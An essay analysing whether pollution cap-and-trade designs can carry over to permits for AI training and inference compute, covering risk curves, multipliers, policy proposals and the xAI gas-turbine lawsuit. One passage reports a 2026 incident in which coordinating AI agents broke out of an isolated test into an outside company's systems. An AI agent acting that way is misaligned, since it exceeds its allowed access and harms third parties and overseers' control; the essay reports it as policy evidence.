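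Risk per FLOP also varies among training runs. A small model for designing proteins could be more dangerous than a much larger one that writes advertisements. Pistillo and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only a few weeks to train on 16 specialized chips. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological data than for other models.

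The risk from a given amount of compute also depends on the developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that some risks come from a company's conduct rather than the properties of any one model. Their examples include how a company handles secret new algorithms and whether it watches for insiders who might sabotage safety-critical systems. Two companies could train identical models with the same amount of compute and still pose different risks if one fails to prevent theft of the model's weights.

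A regulator could remove the largest differences between uses by exempting some of them. The European Union's AI Act, for example, applies its compute threshold only to general-purpose AI models, which leaves out weather simulations. Regulators similarly weight ozone-depleting chemicals by how much damage each does, but that damage depends on the chemical's chemistry, which a laboratory can test. To weight a FLOP, the regulator has to know what the buyer will use it for.

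Geography is the usual reason that pollutants fail condition 1, but it matters less for compute. Anyone with an internet connection may be able to use a model trained on another continent, and a thief can send a copy of its weights anywhere. If two AI developers swapped data centers, the danger to any particular city would stay about the same, whereas swapping plants A and B in the earlier example changed the city's air. In this respect compute resembles carbon dioxide. The danger from a unit of compute varies with what the user does with it, rather than with the user's distance from any receptor.

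Location still matters for enforcement. Pistillo and colleagues warn that providers could move to countries with weaker rules, since customers can use a data center remotely.

### An illustration with a hundred holders

Exempting the weather service doesn't help with condition 2, which requires harm to depend only on the total. Suppose a government caps training at 10²⁷ FLOP and gives each of a hundred developers a share of 10²⁵ FLOP. They all train the same kind of model, and each uses all its shares in one run. One developer then buys the shares of 49 others. This leaves one developer with 50 shares, 50 with one share each and 49 with none.

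Total compute is still 10²⁷ FLOP. The effect on total risk depends on how risk grows with the size of a run. The table below is only an illustration. It sets the risk of a one-share run at 1 unit, except in the last row, and adds up the risks of all the runs.

| How a run's risk depends on its size | Total before trading | Total after trading |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to size | 100 | 100 |
| As size to the power 1.5 | 100 | about 404 |
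| As size to the power 0.5 | 100 | about 57 |
| None below 25 shares, dangerous from 25 up | No dangerous runs | One dangerous run |

If risk is proportional to size, one-for-one trading does no harm. If risk grows as size to the power 1.5, the big run alone carries about 354 units of risk, more than three times the total for all hundred runs before the trade. If runs become dangerous at 25 shares, nobody could have trained a dangerous model without buying permits, so trading creates the only dangerous run.

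With a power of 0.5, pooling instead makes everyone safer. That could happen if the main danger were carelessness or theft, and each additional developer added a chance of an accident almost regardless of the size of its model. Pooling would then reduce the risk by leaving fewer developers.

Nobody knows which of these curves is most accurate, and the answer may differ between kinds of harm. The risk that a model is stolen might depend mostly on the number of developers, while the risk that a model can design a new virus might depend on whether any developer has passed a certain size. The same trade could therefore reduce one risk and increase the other.

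A record of who holds the permits wouldn't be enough to determine the danger either, because the danger depends on how much compute goes into each run, which the permits don't show. The developer with 50 shares could train fifty small models instead of one large one, and the total would stay at 100 under any of the first three curves.

### Why a fixed coefficient doesn't work

Under ambient permits, each plant's transfer coefficient is fixed. Plant B's hundredth ton raises the city's reading as much as its first, so a ton from B counts four times as much as a ton from A no matter how much the plants trade.

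A FLOP has no such fixed coefficient, because trading changes the coefficient the regulator needs. Before trading, the hundred developers are identical, so a regulator who measured the risk per share would give them all the same coefficient and let them trade one for one. But if risk grows as size to the power 1.5, the buyer's second share adds about 1.8 units of risk and its fiftieth adds about 10.6, while each seller that gives up its only share removes 1 unit. The trading ratio that would keep total risk constant therefore rises from about 1.8:1 for the second share to about 10.6:1 for the fiftieth.

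The example of two towns, where harm rose with the square of local emissions, had some of the same trouble. But the concentration of smoke in each town still rose in proportion to emissions, so a regulator could limit the concentration in each town and use the ordinary linear model to enforce that limit.

The linear model could be applied to compute by treating each training run as its own receptor, but there would then be no market for the permits. A FLOP would have a coefficient of 1 for the run that uses it and 0 for every other run, and the standard at each receptor would be a limit on the size of that run. Each run would therefore need its own kind of permit, which would be useless for any other run. This is close to the extreme case Kenneth Arrow described, in which each market has one buyer and one seller.

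### When prices point the wrong way

Markets and taxes of any kind face a more general difficulty. Economists usually assume that if no small change can improve a situation, no large change can either. This holds when the set of things an economy can produce is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. A regulator can then look for the best outcome by comparing marginal costs and marginal damages. If the set isn't convex, a point that no small change can improve may still be far from the best one.

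Suppose two developers divide 100 shares between them, and the benefits of AI are the same however they do it. With 50 each, both have the same marginal risk. If each developer's risk grows as its size to the power 1.5, the equal split is the safest choice, with a total risk of 707 units compared with 1,000 if one developer has everything. If risk grows as size to the power 0.5, marginal risks are still equal at 50 each, but the equal split is the most dangerous choice, with a total risk of 14.1 units compared with 10 if one developer has everything.

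William Baumol and David Bradford showed in 1972 that pollution can create this problem for a whole economy. *Externalities and Fundamental Nonconvexities* (Murty 2006) reports their result that the set of possible outcomes can become nonconvex if pollution does enough harm to the firms it affects. A government might then tax pollution at exactly its marginal damage and still reach an outcome worse than others close to it.

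Baumol and Oates (1988), in *Detrimental externalities and nonconvexities in the production set*, explain that society may then have to choose among several separate outcomes, each better than anything near it. Taxes and prices can move the economy from one point to another, but they can't change the shape of the production set. They may also push the economy away from the best outcome.

David Starrett had found a related problem in 1972 with Arrow's suggestion of creating markets in which polluters would pay the firms they harmed for the right to pollute. Starrett pointed out that a harmed firm can always shut down, after which more pollution costs it nothing. Suppose a laundry earns 100 dollars a day and each ton of smoke costs it 10 dollars, so it closes after ten tons. If it can sell polluters the right to emit smoke at 1 dollar a ton, it could close and sell the rights to a thousand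 tons, earning 1,000 dollars and losing only 100. At any price above zero it would gain by offering more rights, and at a price of zero polluters would want more rights than it would offer, so no price balances supply and demand.

Externalities are called "separable" when the harmed firm's cost function has a particular form. *Separability, Externalities, and Competitive Equilibrium* showed that these externalities cause a nonconvexity of their own, although some economists had argued that taxes on them were especially easy to calculate. Repetto (1987), in *The policy implications of non-convex environmental damages*, used smog as a practical case to study what nonconvex damages mean for policy. In Los Angeles, for instance, extra nitrogen oxides can sometimes lower ozone levels.

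These results apply only partly to compute. If risk grows as the size of a run to the power 1.5, one-for-one trading is unsafe, but the failure that Baumol and Bradford described doesn't occur. In principle, a charge that rose steeply enough with the size of the run could reflect the extra danger. The deeper problem they described occurs when additional compute adds less and less risk, or when the risk arrives all at once.

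A danger threshold is the clearest case. In the illustration, the twenty-fifth of the buyer's 50 shares adds all the risk, and the other 49 add none. A tax equal to marginal damage would therefore be zero on those 49. Spreading the cost of the harm over all 50 shares would charge the buyer for the harm, but if the same price applied to everyone, the fifty developers with harmless small runs would pay it too.

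Starrett's unlimited sales, however, would not arise under a compute cap, because the government would issue a fixed number of permits and the people at risk wouldn't sell any. John Boyd and John Conley made a similar objection to Starrett's approach in 1997. They argued that land, water and air can absorb only so much waste, so a realistic market would limit the rights for sale, and the nonconvexity could be avoided. Murty replies that this argument works for the environment's limited capacity but not for harmful by-products themselves, since firms can always add to them. A fixed compute cap would prevent unlimited sales, but it wouldn't change how the risk of a run grows with its size. The choice between spreading risk and concentrating it would remain. Helfand and Rubin (1994) examined that choice for environmental policy in *Spreading versus Concentrating Damages*.

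### Compute as a stand-in for capability

Condition 3 requires that nothing else harmful moves with the capped unit. This assumes that the unit itself is harmful, but compute is not. A model does harm through its capabilities, when someone misuses it or when it acts in ways its developer didn't intend, and compute is only one of the things that give it those capabilities.

Capping compute is therefore a little like controlling sulfur dioxide by capping the tons of coal that power plants burn. This works as long as every ton contains about the same amount of sulfur. If a plant switches to coal with more sulfur, its emissions rise while its permit count stays the same. Likewise, a developer that finds a better algorithm or better data can train a more capable model with the permits it already has. Compute permits can therefore fail to measure the main harm, rather than only a second kind of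 harm as with an ordinary co-pollutant.

Compute can also add less capability than a regulator expects. The scaling laws that link compute to performance assume that developers increase data and model size along with compute. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that developers of language models will run out of public text written by people between 2026 and 2032, though they may be able to use private data or text generated by other models instead. A developer short of good data could use many permits and gain relatively little capability.

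Some researchers want to adjust for this by counting "effective compute". They would state a limit in, say, FLOP at the efficiency of 2023 algorithms, much as economists adjust prices for inflation. If better algorithms halved the compute needed to train a given model, each FLOP would count twice. There is no agreed method for calculating these weights, unlike the weights for ozone-depleting chemicals. The weights depend on the performance test chosen, since an algorithm may help a lot with mathematics and hardly at all with chemistry.

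### The case for focusing on large runs

Despite these weaknesses, lawmakers have used compute to identify the models that worry them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities and poses systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from attack and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

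Neither law limits the industry's total compute. A thousand runs of 10²⁴ FLOP add up to 10²⁷ without crossing either threshold, but a single run of 2 × 10²⁶ crosses both. In the illustration, the 50-share run would be the only one above either threshold. The laws therefore rest on the idea that condition 2 fails, and that the amount of compute used for each model matters.

Legislators' beliefs are weaker evidence than a measurement of risk, and the European and Californian thresholds differ by a factor of ten, though that gap is smaller in practice than it sounds. Pistillo and colleagues report that the compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At that pace, frontier developers would get from the European threshold to the Californian one in about a year and a half.

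The argument for paying attention to large training runs starts from scaling laws. As developers train larger models on more data with more compute, the models get predictably better at tasks such as guessing the next word. Their practical abilities generally improve too, though less predictably. Pistillo and colleagues infer that the models trained with the most compute are the most likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody has seen before.

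Some abilities also seem to appear suddenly. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when scores rose sharply, and they kept improving with more compute. If dangerous abilities appear the same way, the version of the illustration with a threshold may be the most realistic, and a trade that helps one developer past the threshold could matter more than any number of trades among small developers.

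Other researchers think these jumps come mostly from how people score the tests. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model must get every one right. If its accuracy on each step rises from 50 to 90 percent, its chance of completing the task rises from about 0.1 percent to 35 percent. At 99 percent accuracy, it succeeds about 90 percent of the time. A test that counts only complete successes therefore shows a jump even though the underlying skill improved smoothly.

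Pistillo and colleagues answer that complete success is often what matters. An attacker needs a working weapon, and a recipe with nine correct steps out of ten may be useless. This is persuasive for some dangers, but the threshold would then depend on the task, which is a problem for regulators. Models would become dangerous at one size for cyberattacks and at another for biology, with no reason to expect either size to be a round number.

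Pistillo and colleagues also point out that compute is convenient to regulate. Developers can estimate it before training begins, officials can check it afterward, and nobody can train an advanced model without it. Large runs cost millions of dollars, so a threshold leaves out most universities and small companies. These are good reasons to use compute as a filter that picks out models for officials to examine more closely, which is all that Pistillo and colleagues recommend. If the filter is wrong about a model, the closer examination can correct the mistake. A permit market would need a more accurate measure, because the number of FLOP would directly determine what each developer may do.

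### The case that risk lies elsewhere

The thresholds have less scientific support than they appear to. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that no research shows that models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP are especially likely to cause a catastrophe. They were discussing SB 1047, an earlier California bill that used the same figure and that the governor vetoed in 2024. Most of the bill's supporters described the number as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

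Any fixed number also becomes less meaningful as algorithms improve. Pistillo and colleagues cite research suggesting that better algorithms for language models have had the same effect as doubling compute about every nine months. If that continued, a developer with one share in the illustration could, after about three and a half years, train a model as capable as one that originally needed 25 shares. All fifty small developers could then cross the danger line without buying any more shares. The estimate is uncertain, and its range implies that this could take anywhere from under two years to about five and a half.

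Improvements made after pre-training can have a similar effect much faster. Many raise a model's abilities as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some raise them more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1 percent as much as the original training. A developer with five shares and a good method could therefore match a 25-share run almost at once, and a permit market that counted only pre-training would not account for the gain.

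Small models can also learn from large ones through distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The smaller model can keep much of the larger one's performance at a lower running cost. The table in the illustration added up the risks of separate runs as if they were independent. If the developer with 50 shares let others use its model, some of the fifty small developers might distill it, and the large developer's purchase would then make their runs more dangerous.

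The gap between large and small models can close quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model that matched the full-sized o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 came out. They think models of this kind were probably trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that abilities spread to cheaper models over time, but they argue that new abilities usually appear first in large training runs, which may give society time to prepare defenses.

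That is probably the best argument for concentrating on large runs even if everyone else catches up later. But it makes the premise more modest, since the most dangerous new abilities may well appear first in a handful of runs, but those runs won't remain the only source of danger. A lead of a few months also leaves little time to prepare for, say, a new kind of cyberattack.

A different objection is that a developer can get more ability from the same training run by using more compute for inference. OpenAI's o1, first released in September 2024, works through a problem at length before answering, and it generally does better with more time. By July 2025 nearly all the leading AI companies had adopted this approach, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expected inference to contribute about as much as training to the abilities of frontier models, at least for the time being. In the illustration, a developer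 with one share of training compute and a great deal of inference compute might be more dangerous than the table indicates.

These changes also make it harder to define the size of a run. Estimates of training compute usually include only the final round of pre-training, but the EU also counts fine-tuning and the compute used to generate artificial training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count compute twice when a run fails and has to restart, and whether to count the compute used on an experimental method that doesn't work. If a model keeps learning after its release, the distinction between training and inference could disappear.

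They also raise the possibility that a large model might discover a more efficient design, which its developer then uses to train a powerful model with little compute. It would then be unclear whether the small run should count as part of the large one. Under the rules for plants A and B, no one had to decide whether one ton was part of another.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest regulating the companies at the frontier instead, perhaps those that spend more than a certain amount a year on AI research or compute. This would treat the whole developer as the source of risk, including its small models and its security. SB 53 partly does this with its revenue test, but the law still applies only to companies that train a large enough model.

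Total compute may matter more for inference than for training. Pistillo and colleagues note that someone with more compute can run more copies of a model at once, for example to carry out cyberattacks or spread disinformation. This concern became less hypothetical in 2026, when large numbers of AI agents (models that carry out a series of actions by themselves) worked together and broke into an outside company's systems during what should have been an isolated test. Such an attack depends partly on how many agents are running, not only on the size of the run that trained them.

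The agents in the incident relied on some of the most advanced models available, so it doesn't show that large training runs are harmless. It also doesn't show that harm rises in proportion to the number of agents, because a thousand agents that coordinate may do far more damage than a thousand that work alone. But if ten companies with a hundred agents each posed about the same risk as one company with a thousand, total inference compute would be reasonable to cap, and one-for-one trading would be much safer for inference compute than for training compute.

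## Which permit designs and lessons carry over to compute

Three proposals from 2026 would let companies trade rights to computing power. The first covers only inference and is meant to save energy. The second covers large training runs and requires more permits for riskier ones. Under the third, governments would sell permits to build chips and robots, and rely on inspectors to stop dangerous models. No such market exists yet, so the evidence on how one might work comes from pollution markets, and only some of it applies to compute.

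### Three proposals

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose capping the power that AI companies use for inference. By their estimate, OpenAI alone uses around 10²⁷ FLOP a year to answer queries, about as much as it takes to train a leading model. They leave training out because they fear that a cap on it would hold back research. Each large company would get free allowances, counted in units of power, by this formula:

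allowances = compute used × benchmark × adjustment factor

The benchmark is the number of watts per FLOP that the regulator considers efficient. A company that does better than the benchmark has allowances left over, which it can sell or save.

These allowances trade one for one. That suits cutting carbon dioxide, which mixes uniformly, but a watt from a gas turbine releases more of it than a watt from a dam. Bornstein and Bedi suggest using the adjustment factor to give more allowances to companies with clean power. But a company running on hydropower could then sell its extra allowances to one burning gas.

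The formula also doesn't fix the total number of allowances. A company that does more inference gets more allowances, just as refineries that made more leaded gasoline got more lead rights. Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies would use less compute under their system, but the proof assumes that allowances have a price above zero. In their model, a company that uses x units of compute loses 1/xᵏ in performance and pays a for each unit, so it chooses x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). An allowance price of b raises the cost per unit to a + b. If k is 1 and a and b are both 0.01, the company cuts its compute from 10 units to about 7.1. If the government hands out more allowances than companies need, b falls toward zero, and so does the reduction in compute.

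Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, instead proposes capping the compute available for "high-stakes" training runs. A regulator would identify these runs by their size and by signs of what the models can do. Each run would have a risk multiplier, informed by independent evaluations, that sets how many permits it needs per unit of compute. Developers with better safeguards and a lower risk of misuse would need fewer. Random audits and escalating penalties would enforce the system.

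In this proposal, Christoph accepts that the harm from a FLOP varies between runs, writing that "Compute is not harm." Permits would be one layer of regulation among several.

The most ambitious proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who call it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI down and to let their production of chips and robots grow no more than fourfold a year. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, quote the rule for the permits, which governments sell "to the highest bidder" and companies can trade freely. The public receives the proceeds as a dividend. Growiec and colleagues compare this to a tax on capital that pays for a basic income, and note that a small group would still own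 the chips.

Plan A's permits treat every chip alike, whoever buys it. Other rules govern what companies do with the chips. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the chips would go to data centers that both countries can audit. The two governments would also set a ceiling on how capable models may be and raise it together. (Alexander wrote some of Plan A's text and supports it.)

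The permits therefore control the pace of change more than the danger of any one model. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing the plan for a podcast, describe the market as a way to limit growth to one doubling a year.

### Matching the pollution designs

An ambient permit is the right to raise the concentration of a pollutant at one receptor. The equivalent for compute would be a permit measured in assessed risk, with a separate type for each danger, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. A model trained mainly on computer code might need many cyber permits and few biological ones. Separate permits would stop a developer from offsetting a high biological risk with a low cyber risk, which a single multiplier might allow.

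But pollutant concentrations add up, and instruments can measure the total. Nobody can measure the world's risk of a biological attack that way, and two models that could each help with the same attack may not double that risk. A permit market for compute would also have few traders, since only a handful of companies train the largest models.

For compute, the equivalent of zones is separate caps for different uses or different countries. Bornstein and Bedi's plan gives inference its own zone, and Christoph's does the same for high-stakes training. A developer can move work between training and inference, for example by running a finished model to produce training data for the next one, whereas a power plant can't easily move to another zone. If only one of the two uses has a cap, some work will probably move to the other.

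Caps for separate countries wouldn't protect the people who live there from dangerous models, because anyone can copy a model across a border. They could still keep one country from buying up most of the world's compute. Alexander gives the example of the American economy growing by 150 percent a year and the Chinese by 100 percent. After ten years, the American economy would have grown about nine times as much. Separate caps are useful against the danger of one country pulling so far ahead, but that danger concerns the balance of power and has no equivalent in the pollution markets.

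Regulatory tiering carries over best to compute. Houston's plants may trade annual allowances, but no plant may release more than 1,200 pounds in an hour, however many it buys. A regulator could likewise let developers trade compute but forbid any run above a certain size. If danger starts at a threshold, as in one version of the hundred-developer illustration, the limit would stop the purchase that creates the only dangerous run.

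The limit would need regular revision, since better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with less compute. Plan A avoids this problem by limiting capability instead. But an inspector can count the FLOP in a run as it happens, whereas they can test what a model can do only after the developer has trained it.

### A risk multiplier and its errors

Christoph's multiplier is closest to the weights in a damage-weighted market. Suppose a regulator issues 100 permits and sets the multipliers so that each permit covers one unit of risk. A developer with poor safeguards has a multiplier of 2, so it needs 40 permits for a run that uses 20 shares of compute. At 10 million dollars a permit, that costs 400 million dollars. If better safeguards lowered the multiplier to 0.5, the developer would need only 10 permits and would save 300 million dollars, so it would gain from adding the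 safeguards if they cost less than that.

Suppose the safeguards don't work, but the evaluators think they do. The run gets a multiplier of 0.5 when it should have 2. The developer needs 30 fewer permits than it should, and other developers can use those 30. The table assumes that evaluators rate everyone else correctly and that developers use all 100 permits.

| Rating of the run | Permits it uses | Its actual risk | Actual risk of all runs |
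|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, at 2 | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| Wrong, at 0.5, same size | 10 | 40 | 130 |
| Wrong, at 0.5, and the developer makes it four times as large | 40 | 160 | 220 |

The second row shows how trading spreads the mistake. If an inspector wrongly approved this run under ordinary regulation, the approval wouldn't entitle anyone else to train more, but in a permit market the mistake frees permits that others can use. The third row shows what might happen if the developer responds to the lower cost of compute by training a bigger model.

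The opposite mistake, setting a multiplier too high, wastes useful compute. If a run that should have a multiplier of 0.5 gets 2, it needs 40 permits instead of 10, which leaves 30 fewer for other developers. Total risk falls from 100 units to 70, but society loses whatever those developers would have made with the permits.

Mistakes in opposite directions don't cancel, even if evaluators are right on average. Suppose two developers should each have a multiplier of 1, but evaluators give one 0.5 and the other 1.5. If each holds 50 permits, the first can use 100 shares of compute and the second about 33. Their combined risk is about 133 units, a third more than the cap was meant to allow. If the first developer buys permits from the second, the total rises further.

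A regulator could limit the damage by moving each multiplier only part of the way from 1 toward the value estimated from the evaluation. With multipliers of 0.75 and 1.25, the same two developers would create about 107 units of risk. But a developer whose safeguards really are better would get a smaller reward for them.

The main difficulty is that a training run's risk may become clear only after the developer has used the compute, because the run may produce abilities that nobody expected. With a smokestack, a regulator can estimate the transfer coefficient before approving a trade. Evaluators could base the multiplier on the developer's security and earlier models, but those models are a weaker guide to a run that differs from them, which is when the run matters most.

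One way around this is to require a deposit. Bornstein and Bedi mention a system in which a developer pays a deposit and gets it back with interest if its model causes no safety problems for a set period. Permits could work the same way. The developer of the 20-share run would deposit 40 permits before training and get 30 back if tests later supported a multiplier of 0.5.

If the tests supported a multiplier of 5 instead, the developer would owe 100 permits, which is every permit in the market. Even if it could buy them, the dangerous model would already exist, and someone might steal it. Buying permits after training doesn't make the model any less dangerous. By contrast, a power plant that runs short of allowances can buy them at the end of the year from a plant that has emitted less, and total emissions stay within the cap.

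A multiplier could also rise with the size of the run. If risk grows as size to the power 1.5, the right multiplier is the square root of the size, and a developer that bought all 100 permits could train a model of only about 21.5 shares. But this gives developers a reason to disguise one large run as several small ones, because a 20-share run would need about 89 permits and two 10-share runs would need only about 63 in total. Christoph lists workload splitting among the main problems such a system would have to solve.

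Christoph responds that bank regulators face similar problems, and that imperfect pricing is still better than none. Regulators require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets, even though banks can game the risk weights. The comparison is fair with respect to gaming, but a bank can estimate the losses on a mortgage from the record of many earlier mortgages, and nobody has such a record for catastrophes caused by AI models.

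### Would the riskiest runs win the bidding?

Plants in places where a ton of sulfur emissions did more harm tended to face the highest abatement costs, so allowances moved toward those places. Compute permits would likewise move toward riskier training runs if the developers willing to pay the most for them also trained the most dangerous models.

Suppose ten developers each want to train a model of the same size, and the cap allows only five of the runs. The risks of the ten runs are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 units. Under the same cap, the five winning runs will carry 27.5 units of risk on average if bids have nothing to do with risk, 40 if the riskiest runs attract the highest bids, and 15 if the safest runs do.

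There is some reason to expect the bad case. A model that is good at finding software flaws is valuable both to companies that want to fix them and to criminals who want to exploit them. In the sulfur market, the link between cost and harm depended on where cheap low-sulfur coal was. The link may be stronger for compute, because the same ability can raise both what a model earns and how dangerous it is.

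But there are reasons to doubt it. A company could make a lot of money from a model that handles routine office work and poses little danger. A developer with poor security isn't necessarily rich, and a careful one may be able to outbid it. In the nitrogen market that Deschenes and Weber studied, the cost of cutting a plant's emissions had no systematic relation to the harm they did, so a correlation like the one for sulfur is not inevitable.

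Plan A would sell permits to the highest bidder, and Christoph lists the flow of compute to its most valuable uses as an advantage of trading. Neither proposal includes evidence on whether those uses are also the riskiest. If they are, a multiplier would help, because a risky run would need more permits and would have to be worth more to justify buying them. A government could publish the winning bids alongside safety test results so that researchers could look for a correlation between value and risk after the first auction.

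### Would a strict cap make the problem small?

The sulfur cap was strict enough that the air became cleaner in most places, even though trading moved some emissions toward cities. If compute caps were similarly strict, it would matter less who bought the permits.

The proposals don't provide for such a cut. Plan A lets chip production grow fourfold a year, so after three years factories could make 64 times as many chips annually as at the start. A developer that kept buying the same share could do far larger runs. Bornstein and Bedi's allowances grow with each company's use, and Christoph doesn't say how strict the cap should be.

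In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one supporter prefers a version of the plan with heavy limits on the supply of compute, which he thinks could provide 15 to 30 more years in many scenarios. Such limits would be closer to the sulfur program. But even a deep cut might not prevent a dangerous run, because one developer can pool the remaining compute. In the sulfur program, by contrast, no power plant had boilers large enough to use more than a small part of the national cap.

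In the version of the hundred-developer illustration where runs become dangerous at 25 shares, halving the cap from 100 shares to 50 would still allow two dangerous runs. The cap alone would prevent them only if it were below 25 shares, which would also eliminate more than three quarters of the harmless training. A separate limit on the size of a run would prevent dangerous runs with much less loss of harmless training.

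Saving permits for later use, called banking, creates a similar problem without any trading. When power plants used banked sulfur allowances, the extra emissions were still spread over many plants. But a developer that received five shares of training compute a year could save them for five years and then start a run that used all 25. If a regulator banned banking, as Los Angeles did, developers would have no reserve if demand jumped. The regulator could instead allow banking and apply the limit on run size to banked permits.

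### Who bears the risk, and who decides

The objection that trading moves pollution toward poor neighborhoods has no close parallel in the risk from models, because a model is no more dangerous to people who live near the data center where it was trained. A poor country or an understaffed hospital may be less able to defend itself against an AI-assisted cyberattack, but that would be true whichever developer bought the permits.

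The objection that companies can buy their way out of reducing harm also applies to compute, though in a different form. Under Christoph's plan, a rich developer could pay for a high multiplier instead of improving its safeguards, much as oil companies in Los Angeles bought car credits instead of cleaning up their terminals. This would expose everyone within the model's reach, including many who never used it or shared in the profits.

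Christoph would spend some of the auction revenue on auditing and safety in countries that can't afford them, and Plan A would pay a dividend. Alexander puts the dividend at $25,000 per person when it starts in 2033. Both proposals would give the public some of the gains, but not a way to refuse the risk.

Who decides matters at least as much for compute as for pollution. In Plan A, the United States and China make the main decisions. Alexander describes the other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" that accept the rules in return for a share of the benefits. A critique of the plan, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that a training practice would be banned if a majority of nations thought it unsafe, with each nation's view weighted by its bargaining power. A country with little bargaining power could bear as much of the risk as any other and have almost no influence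 over the rule.

Public hearings help with a refinery but would do little for compute, because a hearing near the data center would leave out nearly everyone the model could harm. Residents do still have a particular claim to be heard about a data center's effect on their air.

### Gas turbines near Memphis

Compute can also cause ordinary local pollution, because chips need electricity and some companies burn gas on site to generate it. When they do, condition 3 fails, because it requires that nothing else harmful rises and falls with the capped unit.

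The best-known case involves xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. International Business Times UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* reports that xAI ran as many as 35 gas turbines at its first Memphis data center. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, said the turbines had no permits. xAI later removed 20 of them and got permits for the other 15.

It then installed trailer-mounted turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile across the state line from its second Memphis data center, Colossus 2. Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that these turbines needed no air permits because they were "temporary" and "mobile", according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

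The NAACP sued in April 2026. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) reports the complaint's estimate that at least 27 turbines, totaling 495 megawatts, could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides and 180 tons of fine particles a year. That is about 17 times the nitrogen oxides the average RECLAIM plant emitted before that program began. The company kept adding turbines, and Mississippi Today put the number at 69 in October. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026) gives a higher plaintiffs' estimate of more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. These emissions figures are allegations about what the turbines could emit, not measurements.

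Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026) describes the nearby community as predominantly Black. There are homes within a mile of the turbines and six schools within two miles, according to *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry’s Illegal Pollution*, by Earthjustice, whose lawyers represent the NAACP. If the air there is as bad as the plaintiffs fear, the area is a hot spot in the strict sense, but only air measurements could confirm that.

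The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the data center was important to national security. Judge Debra Brown refused on October 19, 2026. On October 30 she also rejected the company's own request and ruled that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's clean-air plan. She had not yet ruled on the NAACP's motion for a preliminary injunction, so the turbines could keep running.

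Mississippi approved permits for a permanent gas plant at the site in March. Tom's Hardware reports that the company promised in August to replace the unpermitted turbines with a permitted plant, which could take at least a year. The state's governor opposes shutting the turbines down before then and, according to Our Tupelo, wrote that doing so would cause an "immediate and substantial disruption to the state’s economy".

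Trading compute permits could add to this pollution, although it did not cause it. The complaint's figures imply about 3.4 tons of nitrogen oxides a year per megawatt. If a company bought enough permits to run another 100 megawatts of chips on turbines like these, it could add about 340 tons a year to the air in Southaven. If the seller's data center ran on hydropower, no other town's air would improve in return. Total compute would stay the same, so a regulator who looked only at compute would miss the added pollution.

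One remedy is to enforce a separate air permit, with limits that a company couldn't lift by buying compute. In Southaven, state officials decided that the temporary turbines didn't need an air permit. Residents had to go to court, and the federal government tried to stop their lawsuit. Judge Brown wrote that Congress meant to let individuals sue "even when federal and state governments may, for whatever reason, decline to enforce" the law. Compute legislation that relied on air-quality rules to protect neighbors would need to preserve this right to sue.

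### Plain permits with separate oversight

Because so much can go wrong with a multiplier, there is a good case for letting companies trade compute one for one and dealing with dangerous runs separately, as Plan A does. Companies could then trade in one market at one price, without disputes over ratings. Christoph points out that cloud providers already track how many hours customers use their chips. Permits to build chips may be even harder to evade because, as Growiec and colleagues note, companies have to buy them before the chips exist.

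Alexander describes the oversight in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Chip factories, their customers and data centers would register with the government and accept inspections. Data centers that train AI would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and prove that they were running the code they claimed. Eventually, either government could halt the chips remotely.

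Alexander thinks the rules would raise chip prices by perhaps a few percent. He compares them to controls on drugs such as Xanax, which annoy doctors and patients but, in his view, haven't created a surveillance state. He concedes one substantial loss of freedom, a ban on training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. Alexander reports its calculation that a country would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage with the hidden 1.5 percent. Ordinary phones and computers are a smaller worry, since training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of all those in the world. Under the plan, if production of consumer hardware were on course to double, governments might have to extend cap and trade to it or redesign the chips so that they couldn't train AI.

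Mistakes also have more limited effects under this approach. If inspectors wrongly approve one run, that doesn't free permits for other developers. And inspectors only have to decide whether a run is above or below the ceiling, which requires less precision than setting a multiplier.

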